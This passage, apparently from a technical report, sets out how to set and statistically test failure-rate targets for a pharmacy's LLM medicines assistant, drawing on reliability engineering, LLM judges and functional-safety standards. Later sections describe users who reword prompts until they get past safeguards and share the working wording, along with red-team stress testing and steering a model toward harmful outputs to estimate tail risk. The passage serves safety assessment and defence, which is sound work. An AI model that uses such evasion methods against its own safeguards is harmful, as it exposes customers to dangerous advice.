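where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k demands out of n. This is one side of the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard calculation that Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply to harmful output.

| Failures allowed | Demands needed for hazard A | Demands needed for hazard B | Chance that a service with half the target rate passes |
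|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 15,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 23,700 | 31% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 31,500 | 39% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 52,600 | 57% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 84,800 | 77% |

The chain must choose a row before it starts the test. Suppose it plans a test of 2,995 demands, sees one failure, and extends the test to 4,700 demands to try to pass under the second row. With this option to extend, a service exactly at the target rate would have about a 7.6% chance of passing, not 5%.

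If the chain changes the prompt in response to a failure, it has a new configuration and the count starts again from zero. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that conventional software has the same problem because a repair can introduce a fault worse than the old one. The only way they see to rule this out is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

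### What a clean benchmark can support

Most safety benchmarks that developers use are much smaller than this. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated what eight widely used test suites could establish. A model that gives harmful output on 1 prompt in 1,000 would get through StrongREJECT, a suite of 313 harmful prompts, without a single failure 73% of the time. The same would happen 59% of the time with the 520 prompts of AdvBench, and 12% of the time with the largest suite, which has 2,100 items.

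The same suites are adequate for testing more common failures. A run of 299 prompts without a failure is enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, and seven of the eight suites have more prompts than that. Testing the 5% limit for the stop-smoking service in Utah at the same confidence would take only 59 questions with no failures.

Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a model's failure rate is either p or half of p, and the two seem equally likely. After 520 clean prompts, the odds on the higher rate shrink by a factor of

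[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]⁵²⁰.

If p is 1%, the factor is 0.07, and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If p is 0.1%, the factor is 0.77, and the probability falls only to about 44%. Someone who considers a wrong approval 100 times as bad as a needless delay would want a factor of 0.01. Reaching that factor takes 9,204 clean prompts at a rate of 1 in 1,000.

Comparing the failure rates of two models takes more data than setting a limit on one of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a failure rate of 1%, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 23%. A deployer that switches models because the new one failed twice on a benchmark and the old one failed five times may be reacting to random variation.

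Kaur assumed the failure rates and took only the number of prompts from each suite, so these results don't rank the suites by quality. One of the eight suites measures over-refusal, and another consists of multiple-choice questions.

### The classical limits

Safety engineers faced this problem decades ago, at much lower failure rates. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a flight computer whose probability of failing during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. A computer that just met this target would average about 10¹⁰ hours between failures. Testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.1 million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

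Some engineers hoped to shorten the test by extrapolating from how quickly a program improves as its developers remove bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experimental program. Its failure probability per input had fallen from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

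Littlewood and Strigini show that debugging a command and control system brought diminishing returns. After 40 failures and repairs, the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures that the system had reached by then. After 130, the ratio was 70. They conclude that refining the statistics cannot remove the need to observe a highly reliable system for a very long time.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software most strongly at SIL 4, where the targets are strictest, while another part of the standard states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. Levy and Perl borrowed a limit of one failure in a billion from aviation. The zero-failure formula requires about 4.6 billion tests without a failure to demonstrate that limit at 99% confidence. This is far fewer than the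 2 × 10¹⁸ tests they calculated using Hoeffding's inequality, which is poorly suited to rare failures, but it is still impractical.

The medicines assistant is much easier to test. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing against their one-in-a-billion target would take 1.1 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but 16 days for one that receives one input a month. The assistant receives a dose question about every 26 minutes, and the chain can run many copies at once. If a test conversation takes 30 seconds and 100 run in parallel, 15,000 conversations take 75 minutes.

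Checking the answers takes much longer than producing them. A pharmacist who spent three minutes on each conversation would need 750 hours to judge 15,000 of them. Butler and Finelli make the same point about conventional software, where deciding whether an output is correct can take longer than producing it.

### Matching the test to actual use

The arithmetic so far assumes that the test demands resemble those in service. Zhao distinguishes tests for finding faults from tests for estimating how often a service fails, and compares the first to driving lessons and the second to a driving exam. An instructor makes a learner repeat the manoeuvres that go wrong, while an examiner tries to see something like everyday driving. Exercises in which testers try to provoke harmful output are like the lessons. They help developers improve a model, but the number of faults found is a poor guide to its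 failure rate.

Zhao illustrates this with a study of nine large IBM programs, in which about a third of the known faults each caused a failure only once in about 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

To estimate a failure rate, the test has to follow the operational profile, because the result can depend heavily on the mix of questions. GPT-4o, for example, scored 90.9% on one reading set and 55.2% on another. Benchmarks rarely match a deployment's profile. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 for similarity to one another but only 0.057 for similarity to the real queries. Unless something connects the test to actual use, a test with no failures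 puts no limit on the failure rate in service.

The chain can oversample rare questions here too, and weight the results by the profile. Suppose it tests 3,000 questions about adults' doses and 3,000 about children's, and finds 1 failure in the first group and 15 in the second. Children's doses make up 10% of real demands, so the estimated failure rate is

0.9 × (1 / 3,000) + 0.1 × (15 / 3,000) = 0.0008.

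Without the weights, the estimate would be 16 / 6,000, or 0.0027. The weighted estimate is below the 0.001 target, but the assistant doesn't pass, because the adult figure is based on a single failure and the upper confidence bound is above 0.001. Zhao also warns that weights cannot correct for kinds of questions the test left out.

Before launch, the chain can only estimate its mix of questions. Zhao suggests using a range of plausible profiles in such cases. If children's doses could make up 10% to 30% of demands, the estimate ranges from 0.08% to 0.17%, and the chain should plan for the higher figure.

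*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for specifying a profile precisely. A tester sets out the possible questions and the links between them as a graph and states how likely each one is. The program then draws independent prompts, or conversations that move between related questions. Using prompts designed to extract private email information, *Lumos* showed with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, revealed it at least 24% of the time. Such a result holds only for the distribution in the program, so a pharmacy would still need to draw realistic questions and their proportions from its own records.

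### Different wordings of the same question

Customers can ask the same question in many ways, and a model may answer only some versions correctly. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing only the prompt's format shifted LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

The rate of harmful responses can be just as sensitive to wording. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model being tested. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would respond harmfully to a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes roughly once in 8 million attempts, but to one rewording of that request 28% of the time.

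A test that puts every question in a pharmacist's tidy phrasing could therefore miss most of the failures. Zhao proposes modeling how the service's own users phrase each demand, including how often each phrasing occurs. The chain could take wordings from its telephone notes and website searches, keeping the misspellings and brand names. If it draws whole questions at random from real records, the sample already contains this variation and needs no further adjustment.

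### Tests that are not independent

Generating ten wordings for each of 300 questions gives the chain 3,000 tests, but they are worth fewer than 3,000 independent ones. If the model has the wrong maximum dose for one drug, it may fail on all ten wordings, and if it has the right one, the extra nine add little. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics:

effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

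where m is the number of tests in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With ten wordings and a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 tests count as about 1,580. A clean result would then rule out failure rates above about 1 in 530, not 1 in 1,000. Kaur describes this substitution as a first approximation and recommends a model of the dependence itself for a formal bound.

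A published result can give the failure rate per prompt but not per response. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, which puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response from the card.

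Dependence also matters when one user makes many attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that must pass several stages to complete a dangerous task. Suppose testers try each of four stages ten times, the agent never succeeds, and they want 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task. They can claim this for up to 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps the stages it has passed. A chat that remembers earlier turns may likewise let a user build on partial successes, so the chain should test long conversations as well as single questions.

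### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

To avoid 750 hours of reading, the chain will probably have a language model judge the test conversations. The judge will miss some failures and flag some good answers. If it flags a share t of real failures and a share f of good answers, and the true failure rate is p, the share it flags overall is tp + f(1 − p). Solving for p gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) presents in this form:

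p = (share flagged − f) / (t − f).

Suppose the judge flags 60 of 10,000 dose conversations, or 0.6%, which looks like six times the target. If it catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 0.5% of good answers, the corrected rate is

(0.006 − 0.005) / (0.80 − 0.005) = 0.0013,

or 1.3 in 1,000. About 50 of the 60 flagged answers were fine, and the judge missed two or three real failures.

The correction depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the judge actually flags 0.4% of good answers, the corrected failure rate doubles to 2.5 in 1,000, and if it flags 0.6%, the corrected rate is zero. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of models that recommend films and other products, three of four corrected rates for one catalogue were negative because the judge's false-alarm rate was estimated from very few labelled examples. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge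 Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when a judge barely separates good answers from bad ones.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the pass mark instead. With the error rates above, the judge would flag 0.58% of answers from an assistant exactly at the target and 0.5% from a perfect one. Because these rates are so close, even a perfect assistant would need about 25,000 test conversations to have a 50% chance of passing.

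Having pharmacists read every flagged answer works better for rare failures. Reading sixty answers would take them about three hours and would remove the false alarms. The chain then has to allow only for failures the judge missed. If the judge catches 80% of them, a clean test for hazard A needs about 2,995 / 0.8 = 3,740 demands.

If the judge catches only 20%, the test needs about 15,000. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge about that weak, which was used in production on agents that handle customers' transactions and caught only about a fifth of the patterns of failure. The paper concludes that when such a judge reports a failure rate of zero, this puts no limit on the true rate unless people have independently labelled some of the conversations. The chain can test its own judge on the 400 wrong answers it collected when testing the filter, provided they resemble the failures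 it expects in service.

### Stating the claim

Once the chain has chosen its test, profile and judge, it should write down exactly what a pass would establish. Zhao gives a model claim for an assistant that answers customers' questions about bills. In full, it has this form:

The operator accepts version v of the service only if the probability of a failure of severity 3 or higher in a single billing-dispute conversation has a one-sided 95% upper confidence bound below 2.5%. This criterion applies to customers whose use follows the operational profile Pᵤ. The acceptance is valid for a stated period, provided any changes stay within stated limits.

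Severity 3 or higher covers materially wrong billing advice, disclosing private account details, and telling a customer that a dispute is settled when it isn't. The conversation starts with a new dispute and ends when the customer gets an answer, is handed over to staff, or leaves, or when it reaches its length limit. Zhao records the versions of the judge and its rubric separately from the service's version, because a new judge can change the measured rate even if the service hasn't changed.

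An operator can claim that a deployment meets its target only if the upper bound on the failure rate, not just the best estimate, is below the target. In Zhao's example, the target is 2.5%, the estimated failure rate is 1.8%, and the upper bound is 2.9%, roughly what 12 failures in 667 independent conversations would give. The service doesn't pass, although its true rate may well be below 2.5%. The operator can collect more evidence or improve the service. Zhao chose 2.5% only for illustration, and no one has yet tested the complete procedure on a real deployment.

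For hazard A, the chain's claim could read:

The chain accepts version 1 only if the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of an uncorrected wrong dose or missed interaction in a conversation about a dose or a combination of drugs is below 0.1%. The acceptance covers only customers whose questions follow the profile measured in the pilot. It lasts six months, or until the model, prompt, leaflets or filter changes, if that happens sooner.

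The directors may find a forecast easier to understand. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* expresses reliability as the probability of completing a stated number of future tasks without a failure. With a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, the assistant would have a 37% chance of answering its next 1,000 dose questions without a failure, and almost no chance of going a year without one.

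### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

Random testing becomes expensive when failures are very rare, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each test. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which draws responses from an altered model that fails more often and then corrects for the alteration. They make the unsafe version by adding a vector to the model's internal activity that pushes it towards harmful responses. Each harmful response then counts as

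probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe model.

Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful response once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version gives it once in 10. Each occurrence in the unsafe version's samples counts as 0.001, the ratio of the two probabilities. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, a tester would see about 50 such responses, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001 for the original model. In 500 samples from the original model, the tester would probably see none.

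Angell and colleagues tried this on five fairly small open models with the 313 StrongREJECT prompts, and compared the results with 10,000 ordinary samples per prompt. The estimates generally agreed, using a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. In the ordinary samples, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully at least once to 74% of the prompts, although its single most likely response was harmful for 1.6%.

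This version of the method requires access to the model's weights, so a deployer that rents a model from a developer can't use it. The judge's errors also affect the estimates. Angell and colleagues tested only single questions and models that don't reason at length before answering. Their smallest estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for one prompt, are far too small to confirm with 10,000 ordinary samples. A pharmacy with an open model could use importance sampling to study particular questions about doses, but it would still need the operational profile to combine the results into an overall rate.

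### Forecasting the worst question

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that a small test has not produced. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, which is how often the model would respond to it with the harmful behaviour. They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict rare floods, to estimate the highest such probability among the queries in a much larger deployment.

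Jones and colleagues use Q(n), the failure probability that only one query in n exceeds. Their method assumes that −log Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 has a failure probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a failure probability above 0.1%. The negative natural logarithms are 9.21 and 6.91, so the factor is 0.75. Multiplying 6.91 by 0.75 gives 5.18, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 0.6% for the worst query in 10,000. Another step gives about 2% for the worst in 100,000. In practice, they fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

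The method was tested on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each test used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output from any single query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer.

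A forecast that is too low a third of the time cannot replace a 95% confidence bound. It also assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test, so it doesn't cover customers who change their questions or attackers who adapt. Deployments in the experiments were at most a thousand times the size of the test. The forecast would be more useful to the chain as an early warning. If it predicts that some question in the next year will fail half the time, the chain should look for that question before release.

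Angell and colleagues combined their own estimates with a similar forecast, using 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the highest failure probability among the other 70%. Their predictions were accurate, but they split the requests at random, so nearly every request in the 70% was a rewording of one they had already tested. Predicting failures on unfamiliar subjects would be harder.

### Evidence from deliberate searches

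A skilled search for failures can provide more evidence than a random sample if it succeeds much more often against an unsafe system than against a safe one. In an illustration by Kaur, a team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. One failed attempt by this team is as informative as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at a rate of 1 in 1,000. If the team would instead break a safe model 85% of the time, five failed attempts are less informative than one failed attempt in the first case.

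The chain could check how well its testers detect faults by giving them a copy of the assistant with outdated leaflets and seeing whether they notice. If they miss the planted fault, their tests of the real assistant provide little reassurance.

A search can also prove that a model is unsafe. The method of Nazeri and colleagues explores a model's possible responses to one prompt word by word, favouring paths that seem likely to become harmful, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful responses it finds. The true probability of harm is at least that total. For one request about making explosives, the search proved a minimum of about 6 in 10 million for a small Llama model. Ordinary sampling with the same amount of generated text found nothing harmful, which showed only that the probability was below about 5%.

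This minimum can refute a safety claim but never support one, since the search may have missed other harmful responses. The proof also assumes that nothing later in a response can undo the harm, so the chain could not count a wrong dose that the assistant might later correct. For wrong doses still uncorrected at the end of the answer, the result could quickly refute a safety claim. If one question makes up 5% of the hazardous demands and the assistant provably gets it wrong at least 3% of the time, that question alone causes failures on at least 0.15% of those demands, and the service misses its target for hazard A.

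## Where integrity allocation breaks down for open-ended generation

The method for setting integrity targets was developed for industrial plants and vehicles, where engineers can mostly describe the parts and uses in advance. It assumes that they can list the hazards, specify what a safeguard must do, rely on careful development where testing falls short, and treat failures as accidents that affect one place at a time. All of these assumptions are less reliable for a language model. Some of the pharmacy chain's targets still work, but others need something besides a number. The figures for its assistant are again illustrative.

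### Hazards that nobody listed

In a hazard study of a fuel terminal, the team works from a drawing of the pipes, tanks and valves. They can miss something, but the drawing is finite. A language model has no comparable drawing, so the team has to start from its uses, and customers keep finding new ones. The chain's list of hazards doesn't cover everything someone might ask the medicines assistant. It omits, for example, questions about how much ibuprofen to give a dog, although the drug can poison dogs, and how to hide tablets in the food of a relative with dementia, which may violate that person's rights.

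Some AI developers have borrowed failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers ask how each part of a system could fail. Khlaaf objects that this technique targets defects in single components and misses failures that emerge from the whole system.

A written design domain shortens the list, provided the assistant stays inside it. The chain could let the model answer freely only when a question matches a medicine and a task that the chain has tested, and hand over all other questions. Those other questions are difficult to recognise. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), describes monitors that look for inputs unlike the training data, but cautions that simple boundaries are unlikely to find the gaps when inputs vary in many ways at once, as text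 does.

A standard statistical estimate, due to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, indicates how incomplete the list is. The share of future conversations that will be of a kind not yet seen is about

kinds seen exactly once / conversations read.

If reviewers sort 2,000 conversations by kind and 30 kinds turn up only once, about 1.5% of the assistant's conversations, or 15,000 a year, belong to kinds that aren't in the sample. Most of these are probably harmless, but the estimate can't show which are harmful.

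The chain can also reserve part of its risk allowance for hazards it hasn't thought of. Suppose it tolerates 0.1 serious injuries a year from all wrong advice and reserves 30% of that. This leaves 0.07 for Hazard A, so that hazard's target tightens from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,400.

Nobody can check that the reserve is large enough. If customers act on unforeseen bad answers as often as on wrong doses, and suffer injuries as often, the reserved 0.03 injuries a year permits a rate of

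0.03 / (1,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.05) = 0.000006,

or one dangerous answer of an unlisted kind in about 167,000 conversations. By the rule of three, pharmacists would have to read 500,000 conversations without finding one. The reserve is a sensible margin, but the chain shouldn't present it as a measured rate. Narrowing the domain achieves more. If only 100,000 conversations a year received free-form answers, the permitted rate would be ten times higher, and 50,000 clean conversations would be enough.

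### Filters and the meaning of "harmful"

A shutdown valve has a specification that an instrument can check, such as closing within ten seconds when the fuel passes a stated height. An instrument can't check "produce no harmful output" this way, because whether a sentence does harm can depend on what it means, whether it is true, and what the reader does next. According to TR 5469, a vague specification can undermine even the definition of a tolerable level of safety, because it leaves unclear what the safety function is supposed to do.

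Writing a precise policy doesn't always solve the problem, because some precise policies have no perfect filter, as Amer and colleagues proved in November 2026. For computer programs, suppose a filter could always tell whether a program would ever delete a user's files. Take any program Q, and write a new program that simulates Q in isolation, then deletes the files if Q finishes. The new program is harmful exactly when Q finishes, so the filter's verdict reveals whether Q finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the filter can't exist.

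A related argument, based on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, rules out a filter that blocks every false statement of arithmetic and no true one. Another rules out a perfect filter for messages that lead their recipient to do something harmful. A program can enforce a list of banned phrases perfectly, but people can still express the same ideas in other words.

These results assume ideal conditions that a pharmacy doesn't meet. The recipient in the last argument carries out any instructions exactly, with unlimited time and memory, and Amer and colleagues state that their theorem is not about persuasion. The theorem also doesn't apply to a service that caps the length of its responses, because a perfect filter could then be an enormous table with a verdict for every possible text. However, no general procedure can build the right table for every cap.

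Even without a cap, someone could choose a finite set of texts that covers 99.9% of what a model actually produces, pass the permitted ones and block everything else. This filter would stop every forbidden text and wrongly block fewer than 1 output in 1,000. Building it is hard because someone has to know which texts in the set are permitted.

Most wrong doses have little to do with the theorem. A program can compare a dose with the leaflet's maximum almost instantly, but it can't tell that the dose is unsafe for a customer who hasn't mentioned their failing kidneys, because it lacks that information. The theorem is more useful for rebutting suppliers who promise to block all harmful content and nothing else, whatever a model writes. No such safeguard exists for policies of this kind. Amer and colleagues want anyone proposing a safeguard to separate what they have proved from what they have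 measured and what they expect.

### Limiting actions as well as text

Amer and colleagues favour controlling what a system can do over screening the text that requests it. Filtering text requires predicting what a program will do, which is unnecessary when a monitor checks each action just before the program takes it. If the policy names the forbidden actions, and the monitor sees every action and can stop it, the monitor blocks all the forbidden actions and nothing else.

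Suppose the medicines assistant could request refills. A rule in ordinary software could reject any request without a valid prescription, no matter how a customer got the model to make it.

Integrity allocation helps less when the text itself does the harm. A monitor that has to judge a message before delivering it has the same problem as a filter, and the assistant mainly gives advice. Part of that advice could still become a restricted action. The model would pick the medicine and the age group, and a program would insert the approved dose from the leaflet. The model might pick the wrong entry, but the dose shown would always come from a leaflet.

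Restrictions like this also make the model less useful. TR 5469 describes how a simple limit on outputs can make an AI component behave just like the limiter, which defeats the purpose of including it. An assistant that could only paste paragraphs from the leaflet would not help a parent who had read the leaflet and not understood it.

### When the design doesn't determine the behaviour

IEC 61508 lets developers of conventional software support a strict target with evidence about their development process, because they can't confirm such low failure rates by testing. Khlaaf argues that this approach assumes engineers can determine what a system does from how they designed and built it. Engineers design how a machine learning model is trained, but they can't determine from that design what the model will learn. An engineer could review every line of the training code and still not know that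 the model confuses two drugs with similar names.

Many of the prescribed techniques also have no equivalent for a trained model. Reviewers can prove that a short dosing program never recommends more than eight tablets, but a model's parameters don't form steps they can check this way. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) notes that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle "black box" software. Statistical testing is the obvious substitute, but its use for safety-related software is controversial. Ladkin was writing about machine learning in control systems, but language models present the same difficulty.

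Training also makes safeguards hard to separate. In conventional software, engineers usually design each safeguard so that they can verify it separately. TR 5469 points out that training data added to reduce one risk can alter how a model handles other risks. A developer that adds examples to correct children's doses may change the answers about adults, so it has to test both again.

The best reply is to apply the missing rigour to the data. Khlaaf proposes extending formal methods from the system's design to the history of its data. TR 5469 suggests four checks that connect test data to the hazard analysis:

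- every hazard has corresponding data
- the data cover the reasonable variations of each dangerous situation
- the data are numerous and diverse enough
- results stay stable when an input changes in ways that shouldn't matter.

The chain can't apply these checks to the developer's training data, which it never sees, but it can apply them to its own test questions. For hazard A, it would look for questions about customers who take two products containing the same drug, including some with brand names and misspellings. The assistant fails the last check if it gives a different dose when "paracetamol" is misspelled as "paracetomol".

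Conventional software discipline still matters for the software around the model. Khlaaf mentions an AI system in which a coding error produced a "not a number" value and caused uncontrolled acceleration.

Losing the evidence from development matters little for a target of 1 in 1,000, because the chain can test that rate directly. For a target of 1 in 1,000,000, the chain would need about three million demands without a failure, and no record of careful work by the developer could make up for a smaller test. If the hazard analysis produces a target that strict, the chain should take the task away from the model or add a safeguard that engineers can verify by conventional means.

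### Users who look for failures

An overfilling tank does not seek out the weakest alarm, but a hostile user looks for whatever wording gets past the safeguards. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.001, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63.

The user can then post the successful wording online, and it may work nearly every time for anyone who copies it. The original rate of 1 in 1,000 is no longer much use as a forecast.

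Amer and colleagues give a simple lower bound on the expected loss per conversation, assuming that no conversation has a negative loss:

share of conversations with attackers × probability that an attacker succeeds × smallest loss from a success.

If an assistant has a million conversations a year and 1 in 10,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time, it will produce 50 failures a year, even if it never fails in any other conversation. The share of attackers and their success rate are both guesses, and a popular post about an attack could change them overnight.

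Industrial security standards grade the attacker instead of estimating a probability. IEC 62443-3-3, which covers industrial control systems, uses four security levels:

| Level | What the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse |
| 2 | Deliberate attacks with simple means, few resources and general skills |
| 3 | Sophisticated attacks with moderate resources and knowledge of this kind of system |
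| 4 | Sophisticated attacks with extensive resources and strong motivation |

One could make the same type of claim about the chain, for example that testers with one week, published techniques and no inside knowledge failed to obtain instructions for poisoning someone. Such a claim can't be multiplied into a failure rate. It also goes out of date, because an attack that requires an expert this month may require only copying and pasting next month.

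Khlaaf warns against borrowing other security tools without keeping their purpose. Threat-scoring schemes such as DREAD produce subjective scores and rank weaknesses in a system rather than the harm it does to others. AI developers also call probing a model for harmful outputs "red teaming", but Khlaaf considers it closer to stress testing. In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack to test whether an organisation detects it and responds. The chain needs that exercise too, because staff who notice 500 similar questions from one account can close it. If the service stopped each account after 20 suspicious attempts, the 63% chance of success in the example would fall to 2%, although attackers can open more accounts.

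According to TR 5469, existing security standards cover inputs that break the software, such as by overflowing its memory, but don't adequately cover inputs that make a model compute a wrong answer while the software runs normally. Researchers have proposed defences against this second kind of input, but others have found cases where those defences fail.

TR 5469 also suggests that a developer can sometimes omit protection if attackers could harm only themselves. This is reasonable when a novelist tricks a writing tool into swearing, but it would be a terrible rule when a suicidal customer keeps rewording a question until the medicines assistant names a fatal dose.

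### One flaw, many customers

Valves of the same type wear out at different times, so their failures are spread over many sites and years. Customers of the medicines assistant all use the same model and leaflets, so one fault can affect many of them at once. At its target for hazard A, the assistant fails 20 times a year on average. If those failures are independent, the chance of more than 35 in one year is below 1 in 1,000. But the assistant would also average 20 failures a year if it made none for 49 years and then gave 1,000 customers the same wrong dose in the fiftieth.

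On the earlier assumptions, both patterns cause an average of 0.1 serious injuries a year. In the second, though, the injuries come in clusters of about five within days of one another, which hospitals, regulators and newspapers would not treat as ordinary bad luck.

A limit on the average therefore needs a second limit on the size of any single event, which is what societal risk criteria provide for industrial sites. The chain could decide that no single flaw may reach more than 100 customers before staff have a chance to find it. Suppose a faulty update, if released to everyone, would give 100 customers a day a wrong dose, and pharmacists review the service after ten days. By then the flaw would have reached 1,000 customers, compared with 50 if the chain had released the update to only 5% of conversations.

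Gradual release works only if the review happens on schedule. If the pharmacy chain waits for complaints and needs twenty to notice a problem, gradual release only delays the discovery, and about as many customers receive the wrong dose as in a full release. It also can't protect the chain if the developer changes a rented model without warning. Other pharmacies may rent the same model and suffer the same flaw on the same day, and no single deployer's target covers that risk.

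### Standards for AI in safety functions

TR 5469 sorts AI into usage levels according to its role in a safety system. The pharmacy examples in this table are illustrative.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Pharmacy example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A model that blocks wrong doses |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, but can't make its decisions automatically | A model that flags answers for a pharmacist |
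| B1 and B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety system | A model that writes test questions |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The assistant's own model, whose errors determine how often the filter must act |
| D | Separated so well that it can't affect the safety function | A model that drafts marketing emails |

The required evidence depends on the usage level and the technology class. Under TR 5469, deep learning models are more likely to belong to class II, which needs additional methods, or class III, for which no sufficient methods were known. A language model that blocks doses therefore has the most demanding role and may have no recognised route to approval. A short program that compares doses with a table can follow the existing standards.

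TR 5469 endorses numerical targets. For core functions that nobody can prove correct, it describes deriving an acceptable failure rate from the goals for the whole system and justifying that rate. It adds that statistical evaluation gives no hard upper limit on errors, only a confidence interval for a given distribution of inputs. It defines harm as injury or damage to health, property or the environment, which leaves out rights violations such as revealing a customer's prescriptions.

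As Ladkin points out, TR 5469 contains guidance, not requirements, although courts may still treat it as a description of good practice. Requirements are due in its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* page describes the first part as requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, and BSI adds that the document will include general considerations on how security threats affect safety. The comment period for the third part, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The specification was still a draft on 30 June, when the consultancy Reynolds & Moore presented it in a webinar (*ISO/IEC TS 22440*, 2026).

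Part of that work could matter to the pharmacy, because the assistant's targets are too lenient for any safety integrity level (SIL) and traditional standards set few requirements for systems below SIL 1. In a mailing-list post, *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, the functional safety manager Kindermann (2025) reports that the group drafting TS 22440 was moving towards stricter requirements for AI in that range. Such AI would need managed requirements, version control and solid proof that the concept works. Kindermann complains that people put some data into a system and cheer if it behaves nicely.

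Carmakers have gone further, because their systems can cause harm without any part breaking. In 2018 an experimental Uber car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Ladkin recounts that the car's sensors had detected her, but the software kept reclassifying her during the last five seconds. Uber had also disabled the manufacturer's automatic braking. ISO 21448 addresses designs that work as intended but aren't good enough. A language model that confidently gives the wrong dose has the same kind of fault.

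Under ISO 21448, a developer sets an acceptance criterion, which expresses how much risk may remain, and a validation target, which is the amount of evidence needed to support it. The criterion might be a maximum number of accidents per hour of driving, and the target a number of hours driven without one. The standard leaves the figures to the developer. TR 5469 lists several principles for choosing them:

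- as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), the British duty that the chain has already applied
- GAMAB, a French principle that a new system must be at least as good overall as the one it replaces
- minimum endogenous mortality, under which a new technology must not noticeably raise the lowest natural death rate of any age group
- positive risk balance, which requires less harm in total than without the system.

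ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) extends this work to AI in road vehicles. Developers use it with ISO 26262, which covers faults, and ISO 21448 (*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, 2025). They pass the vehicle's safety requirements down to the AI component. They then refine those requirements using a definition of the possible inputs, safety analyses, and weaknesses found in operation (*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, 2026).

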